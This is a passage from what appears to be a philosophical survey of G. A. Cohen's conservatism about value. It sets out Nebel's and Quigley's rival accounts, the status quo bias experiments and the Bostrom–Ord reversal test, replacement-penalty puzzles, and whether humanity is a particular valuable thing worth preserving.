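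But Nebel describes a kind of case that the answer doesn't cover. Suppose your friend loves her battered old piano. If careless movers drop it, the insurance will pay for a piano that she will eventually love even more, and she will end up slightly better off, even after we count her grief. It still seems that you should save the old piano if you easily can. The reason can't be that losing it would harm her overall, because on balance she would benefit. A better explanation is that you should respect her attachment as well as her welfare. This is plausible, but it adds a principle about how to treat other people's attachments, which Scheffler's point about the nature of valuing doesn't supply.

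Things that nobody values are an even harder case for Scheffler. If a great painting hung unnoticed in a corridor, we would have reason to save it from a fire. Perhaps people ought to value it, but Scheffler doesn't think we must care about every valuable thing, and his conservatism depends on what people do value. He can allow that a fine painting gives anyone some reason to protect it, just as you have some reason to save a stranger's rug. But if this reason comes only from how good the painting is, we would have a stronger reason to save a better painting, and no bias in favour of the one in the corridor.

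### What is good for a statue?

Nebel looks for the reason in the object itself. Nebel's theory, object-affecting conservatism, distinguishes two kinds of value that we find together in people. Your sister is worth caring about for her own sake, which Nebel calls having status-value and compares to what Kantians call dignity. The second kind of value is how well her life is going. If someone is worth caring about for her own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for her. But a thing can have one kind of value without the other. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it is not worth caring about for its own sake, so we have no reason to want it to flourish.

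Now suppose that a fine statue is also worth caring about for its own sake. We then have reason to want things to go well for it. Chipping a statue is bad for it, and grinding it up to reuse the material is worse, so we have reason to prevent both. We have no matching reason to make a better statue from the material, because if nobody makes it, there is no statue for which things have gone badly. Many philosophers accept the same principle about people. They think coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if she had never existed, nobody would have missed out.

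Nebel argues that destruction can be bad for a thing even if existing can't be better for it than never existing, because we should compare whole lives. If a woman dies at forty, her death may be bad for her because a longer life would have been better for her. We needn't suppose that she is badly off while dead. A friendship can likewise go better if it continues, although it isn't badly off after it ends.

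Nebel's theory gives you a reason not to bury something now that will later crack the mosaic that workmen will lay next year whatever you do. Burying it would be bad for a mosaic that is going to exist. Scheffler's theory gives you no such reason if nobody can yet be acquainted with the mosaic. Nebel can also explain why you should put the varnish away. It would be bad for the whale if someone scrubbed it off at noon, but it wouldn't be good for the whale to last for decades. Similarly, interrupting a conversation may be bad for it, but prolonging it past its natural end would do it no good. A pleasant sensation has no status-value, since we want pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it.

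All this assumes that things can go well or badly for a drawing. Nebel is inclined to think they can, and points out that water and sunlight are good for a plant, although a plant has no feelings. Some philosophers think that serving its purpose well is good for an artefact, and Judith Jarvis Thomson extends the idea to inanimate objects in general. But the theory also requires that we have a reason to want things to go well for the drawing. Nebel notes that the philosopher Wayne Sumner is prepared to believe that even mountains and stars can do better or worse on some scale of perfection, but doubts that we have any reason to want them to do better, because they have no point of view.

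Even if drawings have a good of their own, it is hard to say what that good is without first deciding how long they ought to last. Nebel suggests that it may depend on what the artist intended. But suppose a painter makes a mural for a summer festival, intending it to come down in September, and it turns out to be a masterpiece. Most people would want to keep it. Nebel also suggests that the good of an artwork may depend on the features that make it beautiful, which would allow us to keep the mural. But if we switch between the two suggestions depending on which drawings we already want to keep, we have not explained why we should keep them.

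Quigley mentions the possibility that the theory supports the conservative judgment about Mirrored Histories, the case from *Conservatism Reconsidered* in which a crystal appears at t in one history and perishes at t in the other. It is hard to see how it could, because the crystal misses all the time before t in one history and all the time after t in the other, and neither existence, taken as a whole, is obviously worse for the crystal. The Roman poet Lucretius made a similar point about people, who dread the time after their death but don't mind having missed the time before their birth.

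Nebel doesn't insist on the theory, and offers it only as a sufficient condition for having reason to preserve something. Someone who thinks that only people and animals have a good of their own can accept the theory for those cases, and then either add attitudinal conservatism for paintings or conclude that our reluctance to replace paintings has no justification. Either way, the theory is most convincing about people, and Cohen's critics have least to object to there, since hardly anyone thinks it is fine to replace one person with another.

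### Familiarity and contentment

Quigley wants to explain the bias that Cohen says every sane person has, and thinks Mirrored Histories is far too abstract to help. We would hardly question the sanity of someone who was indifferent between the two histories and said that all that matters is how long the crystal exists.

People do show loyalty to the things they live with. Quigley accepts Scheffler's idea that conservatism comes from attachment, but replaces acquaintance with familiarity, because familiarity comes in degrees. You may value an opera house you have never visited and be sorry to hear it has burned down, but you probably won't be as attached to it as somebody who has gone every month for years. You can become familiar with a car in a few intense weeks by taking its engine apart. Familiarity with a home usually grows slowly, and someone too absorbed in work to notice the place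 may live there for years without becoming attached to it.

As we become familiar with a thing, we become more sensitive to what is good about it and come to rely on its place in our lives. Quigley compares this to supporting a sports team. You may know that a rival's loyalty to her team is just like yours, but that doesn't help you enjoy her team's victory. Because we depend on familiar things, losing them hurts, and we usually need time before we can welcome a replacement. Quigley counts this as a harm, and therefore a reason to keep the thing.

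The theory applies to Cohen's eraser as easily as to a painting. Quigley imagines someone offering Cohen a new eraser with a tiny, pretty illustration on it. The new one would have slightly more value, but Cohen could still have reason to keep the old one. Scheffler limits his conservatism to things that people at least believe to be valuable independently of their own attachment. Quigley sees no need for this limit, because people resist losing a loved eraser much as they resist losing a loved picture.

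So far this is mostly psychology. If attachment makes us pass up improvements and then grieve when we accept them, we might do better to train ourselves out of it. Quigley defends attachment by appealing to Cohen's idea of accepting the given, and connects it with contentment. A woman who loves her husband but would leave him for a slightly better man will probably have a worse life than a woman who loves the husband she has, even if the first woman finds a better man. People shouldn't put up with just anything, and large improvements can still be worth making. But someone who is always ready to replace any part of her life will enjoy very little of it.

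This benefit is hard to pursue deliberately. If you keep a teapot only after calculating that the contentment of keeping it outweighs the advantages of a better one, you have already made the sort of comparison that contentment is supposed to spare you. Quigley offers two models of a bias that avoids this. In the first, a person treats a familiar thing as, say, 1.2 times as valuable as it is. A teapot worth 100 then counts as 120, so she won't replace it with one worth 110 but will replace it with one worth 130. Many choices stop being close, so she doesn't need to think about them. In the second, the bias affects when she starts to deliberate, and she doesn't consider new teapots until the old one has become enough of a nuisance. The second model is closer to what we mean by taking something as given.

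However, Quigley's account seems to misidentify the harm. Suppose a pill could painlessly transfer Cohen's attachment from the old eraser to the new one. If the reason to keep the old eraser is that losing it would hurt, the pill removes most of that reason. But Cohen wanted to keep his eraser, not merely to avoid being upset, so he would probably have refused the pill. People grieve because they think they have lost something, so the grief can hardly be the main thing that makes the loss bad. Quigley could answer that taking such pills regularly would destroy a disposition that is good for us. That may be true, but a single pill would do little damage.

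Quigley openly explains conservatism by reasons that are not themselves conservative. A maximizer can take into account both that losing what we are attached to is bad and that the disposition to become attached is good. Quigley concludes that conservatism and maximizing value don't conflict in the end, whereas Cohen offered conservatism as an alternative to maximizing.

The theory also differs from Cohen's because it applies to bad things. People who grew up in a suburb may love their way of life, and such suburbs may later turn out to be bad for the climate and for the fair distribution of wealth. On Quigley's account, these people are conservative about something unjust, perhaps through bad luck rather than any fault of their own, and breaking their attachment harms them even if justice requires it. The harm may be a reason to make the change gently. Cohen can support an equally gentle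 change if he counts their attachment as personal valuing, but he would deny that an unjust arrangement is worth keeping for its own sake.

### Putting back what was lost

Quigley presses Nebel hardest on restoration. Nebel says that we should restore the old All Souls after it has become a Christian rock label, because the rock label is less worth caring about for its own sake. The verdict about Aristotle similarly rests on the judgment that the original is more worth caring about than the fake. Quigley objects that these examples compare things of unequal value, and since anyone would prefer the better thing, the examples don't reveal any loyalty to the original.

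To test whether loyalty could justify the bias, suppose that last week's reforms changed All Souls so thoroughly that it is now a different institution, an excellent graduate college exactly as valuable as the old one. Suppose too that we can still reverse the reforms. If we should, the reason can't be that the old college was better. On Scheffler's view, the Fellows may well have a reason to reverse them, since they are attached to the old college and hardly know the new one. Nebel concedes that this is a natural account of the reason to restore the old college, and that it sensibly allows loyalty to shift as people grow attached to the new one.

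On Nebel's theory, we may have reason to bring the old college back if that would be good for it, but we also have reason not to destroy the new one, which is equally worth caring about. Quigley thinks the theory should if anything favour the new college, because the old one has already suffered the harm of destruction. But if destruction is bad because it shortens a thing's existence, restoring the old college would undo part of that harm. Both colleges would then have the same kind of claim, and nothing would favour the old one. The new college may even have the stronger claim, if it is worse to end after a week than after nearly six centuries, as most people think it is worse to die at twenty than at ninety.

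Nebel replies that once a thing has gone, it isn't clear what we are attached to. If we can be acquainted only with what exists now, we must be attached to our memory of the thing, and it is hard to see why that would be a reason to restore the thing itself. If attachment to a memory did give us reason to restore something, attachment to a daydream should give us reason to create something, and we would no longer be biased in favour of the past over the merely possible. This argument has less force against Scheffler, who rules out attachment only to things that have never existed. But he then has to explain how people can be attached, as Nebel thinks they can, to parts of their heritage that vanished before they were born.

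Quigley accepts the comparison with daydreams. Somebody might spend years designing her dream home, from the floor plan to the curtains. If you are going to build her a house, it seems better to build that one than a very different and slightly better one, even if you can reliably predict that she would come to value the other slightly more. Ignoring her design would be disrespectful. Quigley infers that attachment can favour creating a thing that has never existed, although it usually favours existing things because they are much easier to get to know.

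A follower of Scheffler could say that her plans exist even if the house doesn't, so she is attached to something real. Either way, attachment no longer reliably favours what already exists. An architect may love her design for a new college as much as the Fellows love the old one, and her attachment would then give her the same kind of reason to demolish the old college as theirs gives them to keep it. The Fellows probably outnumber the architects, but Cohen didn't mean his argument to depend on how many people are attached to each college.

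Attachment also explains only part of why we might want the lost second book of the *Poetics* back. Nobody alive has read it. A scholar who has spent thirty years reconstructing it from fragments and summaries may still know it better than most of the books she owns, and Quigley's account gives her a reason to want it back. The rest of us have hardly any attachment to it, and if we want it back, curiosity or the belief that Aristotle's book was better than the fake would explain that just as well.

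### Planets and asteroids

Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve distant planets, and wilderness that no human has touched, even if destroying them would make way for something more beautiful. Nobody is acquainted with these places, so on Scheffler's theory nobody has a reason to preserve them. On Nebel's theory, being blown apart is bad for a planet, and if planets are worth caring about for their own sake, we have reason to prevent it.

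Quigley doubts that we can learn much about the conservative disposition from such cases, since hardly anyone has everyday intuitions about remote planets. People also don't seem very responsive to status-value in general. Many happily eat pigs and cows from factory farms, and a pig is surely a better candidate for status-value than a planet. This is a good argument against explaining ordinary conservatism by sensitivity to status-value. But Nebel's theory is about what we have reason to do, and people who eat factory-farmed meat may be making a mistake.

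Quigley makes a better point about the planets. Quigley suggests that Michael Otsuka's asteroid example, which Cohen's essay discusses, may show that remote things of beauty deserve preservation, but not clearly more than they deserve creation. Suppose you can press one of two buttons. The first saves a beautiful ringed planet, far beyond the reach of any telescope, from a collision. The second lets the collision happen and gathers the debris into a slightly more beautiful ringed planet. If you would be just as happy to press either, you want beautiful planets to exist, but you have no bias towards the one that already does.

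Intuitions about the two buttons are likely to be weak. Nebel would press the first, but a participant in the workshop on Cohen's draft thought we would feel no regret if God replaced some remote valuable things with better ones. Quigley adds that if planets have status-value, we could say they have moral claims, or something like them, without appealing to conservatism. But a claim not to be destroyed would itself favour an existing planet over a possible one, so this renames the reason without much changing its effect.

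### Where the reason comes from

The following table compares the four possible grounds for a conservative reason. The first is the ground on which Cohen based particular valuing.

| Is there a conservative reason to... | Existence and final value | Valuing | The thing's own good | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| varnish the chalk whale? | Yes | No, if we value it as fleeting | No, if lasting longer does it no good | Only if someone is attached to it |
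| keep a pleasant sensation? | Yes, unless Cohen excludes it | No | No | No |
| restore last week's All Souls in place of an equally good college? | No | Yes, for those attached to it | Yes, but no more than to keep the new one | Yes, but it fades |
| save a masterpiece nobody has noticed? | Yes | No | Yes, if paintings have a good | No |
| save a remote planet? | Yes, if it has final value | No | Yes, if planets have a good | No |
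| keep Cohen's eraser? | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| keep an unjust institution that its members love? | No | No, if it isn't worth valuing | No, if it isn't worth caring about | Yes, though justice may outweigh it |

Valuing and familiarity can justify a bias towards things people live with, but they work poorly for things nobody knows, because they base the reason on people's attachment to a thing rather than on the thing itself. Scheffler still requires that the thing be worth valuing, so on his view a fine picture differs from an eraser. Quigley drops even that distinction and treats particular valuing as really a form of personal valuing. The admirer in Toronto who has never seen All Souls would then have little reason of his own to object if somebody replaced it, and could object only on behalf of the Fellows.

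Nebel's theory gives the admirer a reason, because anyone can care about what is good for a college. It is also close to Bader's suggestion that existing things have a status we should respect. But it makes loyalty to a statue depend on whether things can go well or badly for the statue. Cohen didn't have to claim that they can, because he thought it was enough that the statue existed and was valuable.

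We can test what is left of Cohen's own position on the crystals in the sealed cave, which we could dissolve and regrow in a slightly finer form. Nobody has seen them, so nobody is attached to them, and it is doubtful that anything is good or bad for a crystal. If we still have a reason to leave them alone, Cohen was right that existing and being valuable can be enough to give us a reason to preserve something. If we don't, his thesis is probably true only of things that somebody loves or that have a good of their own, and we can explain our reason to preserve those things without it.

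## Is the bias an error of reasoning?

Someone who would rather not dissolve the crystals in the sealed cave may treat that reluctance as evidence of a reason to leave them alone. But psychologists and economists have found that people tend to favour the way things already are, even when it is no better than the alternatives, a tendency they call status quo bias. If this bias produces the reluctance, people would feel it whether or not they had a reason to leave the crystals alone, so the feeling would be poor evidence for Cohen's thesis.

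### Mugs, towels and electricity

The economist Jack Knetsch ran the classic experiment in 1989. He gave some people a coffee mug and others a bar of chocolate, and then offered to let them swap. A third group simply chose between the two. According to Coglode's *Ownership Bias*, a short summary of the study, 218 people took part. About 90 per cent of those who had received a gift kept it, as Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, report. Chance decided who got what, so about half of them should have ended up with the gift they liked less. (This holds even if most people prefer mugs. If 70 per cent do, then 30 per cent of those holding mugs should want to swap, and 70 per cent of those holding chocolate.)

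The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though less strongly. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, used Knetsch's design in a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave each household a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered an exchange at the end of the interview. In about 2,800 decisions, 32 per cent of respondents traded (38 per cent of those with a towel and 28 per cent of those with a notebook). Those who traded were also more likely to move house in the following year, so reluctance to trade these items may be related to reluctance to leave a home.

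The cause of such results is unclear. Economists often explain them by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. But Fehr and Kübler measured loss aversion separately, using hypothetical bets, and found that it didn't predict who traded.

Keeping a mug need not be a mistake, since the students may have grown fond of their gifts, as Bostrom and Ord point out. Fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a study of Californian electricity customers, because people are unlikely to grow fond of an unreliable supply. Some of the customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and researchers asked them all to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the others were getting.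 Of the customers with an unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable one.

Chappell once called Cohen's argument the best objection to utilitarianism he had encountered. *Against Conservatism About Value*, an online essay written in response, explains the argument's appeal by status quo bias. The essay grants that explanations of where an intuition comes from are often too vague to discredit it, but this one is specific. Cohen's thesis is that we should keep existing things even when something better is available, which is exactly what people with the bias would be inclined to do anyway.

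The experiments mostly concern people's own mugs and electricity, so they bear most directly on personal valuing, and less directly on cases like the crystals in the cave, which nobody owns. But the tendency seems to extend beyond things people own. Nebel (2015) notes in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that people tend to regard existing things as good, and things that have existed for longer as better. This could explain why we are more reluctant to destroy the long-admired *David* than the newly finished *Eve*.

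Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which the error is plain. Subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a one-third chance of saving everybody. When other subjects were told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. Both descriptions fit the same outcome, so the choice should not depend on which one people read. Cohen's conservative doesn't make this mistake, because losing the *David* and never getting the *Eve* are different outcomes, and she may have a reason to treat them differently.

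### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for an irrational preference for the status quo. It applies to any quantity that could go up or down, such as the number of Fellows at a college. If a Fellow objects to both raising and lowering the number, she seems to think that the present one is about the best. That would be a surprising coincidence, so she owes us an explanation. If she can't give one, we have grounds to suspect that she prefers the number only because it is the current one.

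They devised the test for a debate about human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise intelligence by safe genetic means. Most of them would presumably also oppose lowering it, so they need to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one.

The reversal test provides evidence of bias but does not prove it, and a preference for the status quo can pass the test for ordinary reasons. In examples from Nebel, changing the United States to the metric system might cost more than it is worth, and someone who is happy with his Apple computer may not want to risk an unfamiliar one. A cyclist may keep to a longer route to avoid the nuisance of working out the best one every time. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified.

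Cohen knew about the test and thought it did not apply to him. In a footnote he pointed to the second paragraph of the article, where Bostrom and Ord say they will ask only whether the long-term consequences of enhancing intelligence would be good. They leave open whether moral constraints of some other kind also matter. Since Cohen's thesis allows that keeping the *David* may produce less value, he could say they were asking a different question.

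This reply fits the wording of the article, but the suspicion of bias remains. If a habit of favouring existing things leads people to judge that the *David* should stay, their judgment is suspect whether they say that keeping it would be better or that we have reason to keep it, since the same habit would produce either claim.

Nebel also objects to Cohen's footnote on the ground that claims about reasons can affect which outcome is better. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. If we count only deaths, it would be better to save the strangers. But Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which you leave your mother the lifebuoy is better overall, because in that world you act rightly. Similarly, if we have reason to preserve the *David*, the world may be better in one respect when we do. If Cohen thought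 of the bias b as extra value, as Bader believes, the footnote helps him even less, because his thesis is then a claim about the value of outcomes.

### Could the bias be rational?

Nebel agrees with Pugh and colleagues that Cohen's view involves status quo bias, but denies that this makes the view irrational. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as an inappropriate preference, so on their definition it cannot be rational. Nebel instead defines the bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and asks whether such a preference can ever be based on a good reason.

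Cohen doesn't think that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something. If a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, and to change all the signs and everyone's driving habits, many people would say that Parliament had no reason to refuse merely because people drive on the left now. But other changes destroy something worth keeping for its own sake. If Cohen is right, that gives us a reason against the change, and we have it only because the thing already exists.

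The Fellow who opposes both a larger and a smaller college may therefore have an answer, which is that either change would damage a valuable way of life that already exists. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change could still outweigh the damage.

Cohen's thesis does not justify every reluctance to give something up. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected so strongly that the company brought the old one back. Nebel doubts that the thesis justifies their objection, because the old drink was not valuable for its own sake, although he allows that some people may have valued it as part of their culture.

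He also argues that many economists are poorly placed to call the bias irrational. They often assume a subjective theory, on which we have reason to prefer something only if the preference helps us satisfy our other preferences. On this theory, they can criticise preferences that rest on ignorance, but people often favour the status quo when they know just as much about the alternatives. They could require us to ignore which option is the status quo, but that would assume that the status quo doesn't matter, which is the point at issue. They could also call the preference arbitrary, but a preference for what exists now seems no more arbitrary than a preference for what is good for me, since "now" and "me" both depend on who is speaking and when. To say what is wrong with favouring the status quo, they would have to claim that nothing about the status quo makes it worth preferring, and a subjective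 theory doesn't include reasons of that kind.

This shows that the bias would sometimes be rational if Cohen's thesis were true, but Nebel says he is not offering a new argument for the thesis. The critic asks why we should believe the thesis when we would probably find it attractive even if it were false. To answer, a conservative needs evidence that doesn't come from the bias itself.

Mirrored Histories may provide a little evidence. Neither history of the crystal is the status quo for someone who compares them from outside, so a preference for the status quo can't explain her judgment. Loss aversion still might, because only one of the histories contains a loss. An experiment could also test whether people are more reluctant to replace a fine fresco than an electricity tariff, after allowing for expense and fondness. If they were not, the fresco's value would seem to have nothing to do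 with their reluctance. If they were much more reluctant, a general preference for the status quo would not explain the difference.

A conservative may object that the charge of error would apply too widely. The tendency to favour what we already have presumably also helps to explain why parents prefer their own children to better-behaved ones, and nobody concludes that parents should be willing to swap. The critic can answer that there are many other grounds for parental loyalty, starting with what children need. This seems right, but it means that the charge is strongest where other grounds are hardest to find, as with statues and crystals.

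Nebel also warns that someone who accepts Cohen's principle may give it too much weight, or use it to rationalise a preference that really comes from habit. He thinks we should be especially careful when the status quo contains injustice, because ending the injustice usually matters more than keeping the valuable things that would be lost with it.

### Preferences that change

Even if the debunking charge fails, the bias could still be incoherent. Cohen's conservative changes her ranking of the two statues after someone exchanges the *David* for the *Eve*. Nobody can rationally hold both rankings at once, but she holds them at different times. Nebel borrows a model from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a person's preferences depend on a reference point, which here is what already exists. The conservative's preferences are consistent at each reference point.

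If your preferences change, a clever trader may be able to lead you through a series of exchanges back to what you started with, charging you at each step. A conservative who follows Bader's inequality avoids this, at least with valuable things. Every exchange it permits leaves her with something more valuable than before, so no series of them can bring her back to where she started.

Another worry is that preferences which adjust to circumstances may only express resignation. Nebel discusses an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey in which Erin trains for years as a dancer, fails, becomes a painter, and then brings herself to prefer painting. Dorsey doubts that a painter's life is now better for her just because she prefers it, and he thinks status quo bias disqualifies the preference. If he is right, the bias looks much like sour grapes. The economist Amartya Sen gives a more troubling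 example of a dominated housewife who comes to accept her position.

Nebel answers that the housewife's preference is irrational because domination is bad, so we can condemn it without condemning every preference for the status quo. Erin's case is less clear. If she could now succeed as a dancer and went back, she would lose her conception of herself as a painter, an existing thing of some value. Nebel counts this loss as a reason to go on painting, though perhaps a very weak one.

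### One penalty or many years of it

The second argument in *Against Conservatism About Value* concerns when the badness of a replacement occurs. Suppose replacing a child carries a one-off penalty of 1,000 units at the moment it happens. If the new child would be happier by 1,500 units, the exchange produces a net gain of 500 units, yet conservatives would still want to forbid it.

Now suppose the penalty lasts as long as the original would have lasted. In one world, a barely happy person lives forever. In another, this person dies after 100 years and a slightly happier person takes their place, and so on every 100 years. If each replacement makes things worse, the second world keeps getting worse, even though the people in it eventually become extremely happy.

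A reply posted below *Against Conservatism About Value* defends the one-off penalty by pointing out that conservatives should be moderates, as Cohen was, and can accept a replacement that is sufficiently better. The example of the child makes the penalty look worse than it is, because we also object to killing children, and parents love their own. If a church lost a fresco and got a new one that was better by much more than the penalty, few people would be appalled.

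Another problem with the one-off penalty is that it stays the same while value can build up over the years. If the *Eve* would be worth one unit a year more than the *David*, its advantage will exceed a penalty of 1,000 units in a little over 1,000 years. So even a tiny improvement would justify destroying the *David* if the *Eve* lasted long enough.

Another reply below the essay suggests a penalty proportional to the value the original would have gone on to produce. Suppose the *David* would have been worth 100 units a year for another 2,000 years, or 200,000 units in all, and the penalty is 5 per cent of that, or 10,000. An *Eve* worth 101 units a year would gain only 2,000, so the *David* should stay. An *Eve* worth 110 a year would gain 20,000, enough to justify the exchange. Cohen seems to have wanted this kind of moderate bias.

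According to the same reply, the example of the immortal miscounts the value of long lives. Suppose the immortal has 10 units of happiness a year. After 100,000 years she has had a million units, while somebody who has 1,000 units a year and dies at 100 has had only 100,000. So the immortal has a far better life than any of the supposedly fortunate people in the other world, and it is not obvious that theirs is the better world. But this doesn't refute the example, because at any time after the first century the person alive in the other world is happier than the immortal, and the total happiness there is greater even though each life is shorter.

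Frescoes avoid this complication, since nobody has to die. Suppose a church has a fresco worth 10 units a year, and every century it replaces its fresco with one worth 1 unit a year more than the last. Each replacement carries a permanent penalty of 2 units a year. After fifty replacements, the fresco is worth 60 units a year but the penalties total 100, for a net value of −40. It is hard to believe that keeping the first fresco would have been so much better. A conservative could say that the penalties should fade over time, but she would have to explain why.

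She need not be embarrassed every time her view condemns a series of improvements. Suppose a church has a fresco worth 100, each loss carries a one-off penalty of 5, and the church makes ten replacements, each worth 4 more than the one before. It ends with a fresco worth 140 and penalties of 50, a net 90, which is worse than staying at 100. If it had gone straight to the last fresco, the penalty would have been only 5. The extra 45 reflects the loss of nine other fine frescoes, and it seems reasonable to mind that.

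The argument about the immortal also relies on transitivity. It assumes that if each stage is worse than the one before, the last stage must be worse than the first. Larry Temkin doubts this assumption because of cases that have nothing to do with conservatism. In Nebel's example, a very long life with two years of excruciating torture seems better than an equally long life with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of something milder again. After enough steps, we reach a life whose only added misfortune is one mosquito bite a month, which seems much better than the first. Nebel tentatively suggests that, if Temkin is right, we may have to compare options with some baseline, and that the status quo is a natural one. Most people would find it easier to give up Cohen's thesis than transitivity, so a conservative would do better to look for another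 answer.

### Caring about survival but not creation

The philosopher John Broome (2005) describes a common moral instinct about people. We care about making people's lives go well, but we treat the wellbeing of a person who is added to the world as ethically neutral. Cohen's bias is similar, because it favours a vase once the vase exists but gives nobody a reason to make one.

Suppose a potter might never make a certain vase (Never), might make it and have it smashed within a week (Smashed), or might make it and have it survive (Kept). If neutrality means that making the vase leaves the world equally good, then Never is as good as Smashed and as good as Kept, so Smashed and Kept are equally good. But anyone who cares about the vase's survival must think that Kept is better.

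We could give up one of the equalities. If Never is as good as Kept, it is better than Smashed, and we should avoid making vases that will not last. The mere destruction view has the same difficulty with snow sculptures. If Never is only as good as Smashed, it is worse than Kept, and a bias meant to protect existing things gives us a reason to create durable ones. The difficulty concerns the extra weight that Cohen's conservative gives to survival. She isn't neutral overall about a fine new vase, because she thinks it adds value to the world.

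A subtler suggestion is that Never is neither better nor worse than the other two outcomes, nor exactly as good as they are. This fits Broome's remark, quoted in Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, that we do not think only "a single level of wellbeing is neutral". But suppose Kept is better than Smashed by 10, and the potter can make the vase durable only by chipping a statue, which is bad by 4. Kept with the chip is still better than Smashed. If Never were better than Kept with the chip, it would also be better than Smashed, and making the vase would not be neutral. So Never is not better than Kept with the chip. This is odd, because we would expect the result of adding something neutral to something bad to be bad.

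O'Brien replies that reasons need not be transitive, although a ranking of the three outcomes by how good they are must be. O'Brien's principle ties each reason to a time, so there can be a reason to conserve the vase once it exists even if there was none to make it. Similarly, you may have no reason to make a promise but have a reason to keep it once you have made it. The reply also helps with the frescoes. The church may have had a reason to keep each fresco while it existed, but it doesn't follow that the church is worse off with the last one than with the first.

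This reply faces a problem when people plan ahead. Suppose a town council decides to commission a mural for a bare wall and have a slightly better painter cover it with another ten years later. Neither mural exists yet, and neither will exist unless the council goes ahead, so the council has no reason of O'Brien's kind to object to the plan. Ten years later the first mural exists, and the reason to keep it may outweigh the small improvement. The councillors need not have reasoned badly on either occasion, but they could have foreseen the second decision and should have considered it before hiring the first painter.

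## Is humanity a particular valuable thing?

Cohen applies his thesis to human beings as well as to statues and colleges. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he asks whether we should eliminate envy by genetic manipulation, and answers that he would not want to eliminate all our bad features. He conjectures that this is partly because these features are "part of the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. He then gives two reasons to preserve human beings as they are: they have a certain form of value, which calls for particular valuing, and "they are us", which calls for personal valuing.

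It is easy to see what is destroyed when someone grinds up a statue, but harder to see what would be destroyed if children born in the next century felt no envy, since nobody now alive would lose anything.

### What would the valuable thing be?

One candidate is the people now alive, each valued separately. Cohen's thesis is most convincing here. But nearly all of these people will be dead in a hundred years, and looking after them doesn't require that there be later generations.

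In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns begins with the ordinary view that humanity is all human beings taken together. On this view humanity, like other biological species, survives the deaths of individual members but ends when the last human being dies, just as the dodo ended with the last dodo.

Pugh and colleagues find a third candidate, human nature, in Cohen's remarks about envy. By human nature they mean the traits and capacities that people typically share. Opponents of human enhancement often claim that human nature has special value, but struggle to say why traits that evolution produced blindly should have it. Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, discuss Francis Fukuyama's fear that enhancement would make us lose some valuable feature of being human, which he could not define and called Factor X. Critics replied that if Factor X is so valuable,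 we could enhance that too.

Cohen's view helps with both difficulties. If we had evolved a different nature, that would have been the one to keep, so nobody has to show that ours is better than the alternatives. And a conservative can turn down more Factor X if getting it would mean losing the nature we have.

However, human nature is an odd thing to value as a particular, because other creatures could have it too. Suppose creatures exactly like us evolved independently on a distant planet. If we died out, human nature would survive there, much as beauty survives the loss of one beautiful statue. Anyone who thinks something irreplaceable would still be lost must value something with its own history, such as our line of descent or our civilisation.

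The fourth candidate is civilisation, which includes the languages, arts, sciences and memories that people hand on. An article in the New Statesman (2020) describes philosophy, literature, sport and religion as parts of an enterprise that spans generations and has its own history. Such an enterprise is more like All Souls than like beauty, because it began at some time, has changed since, and could end.

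The choice of candidate determines which events count as a loss. The table shows whether each event would destroy the thing we are supposed to value.

| | People now alive | The species | Human nature | Culture and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive dies, leaving descendants much like us | Yes | No | No | No |
| We die out, but creatures exactly like us live on a distant planet | Yes | Yes, if a species is a line of descent | No | Yes |
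| A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gene editing removes envy from all future children | No | No | Perhaps in part | No |
| Everyone transfers their mind to a computer | Disputed | Yes | Only if it includes having a human body | No |

Finneron-Burns imagines a virus whose victims still belong to the species *Homo sapiens* but can no longer use complex language, make music or do science. She suspects that many people would say humanity had not survived. If so, the survival of the species isn't all they care about.

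### Frick's two reasons for survival

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two answers to why we should ensure that humanity lasts. The first is that, other things being equal, we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives ever lived. The second is that humanity has final value, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value.

Suppose that either ten billion people live in each of the next hundred centuries, or a trillion people live in the next century and nobody lives after that. The total number of lives is the same, and suppose the lives are equally long and happy. Someone who only wants there to be as many happy lives as possible has no reason to prefer the long history. Most people would prefer it, and the second answer explains why, since humanity lasts a hundred times longer. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to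 Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that a conservative attitude also explains why people who hope for a long human future don't usually want the population to be as large as possible at any given time.

The second answer follows Cohen's pattern, and Frick cites the 2004 draft of Cohen's essay. Frick thinks humanity is valuable because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, much as a statue is valuable because of its beauty. But he thinks we should cherish humanity itself, and cherishing a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more of its kind. Finneron-Burns gives the example that people can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting a second one.

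Frick needs only part of Cohen's thesis. He can defend the survival of humanity without saying anything about better replacements, because in the ordinary case of extinction nothing takes humanity's place.

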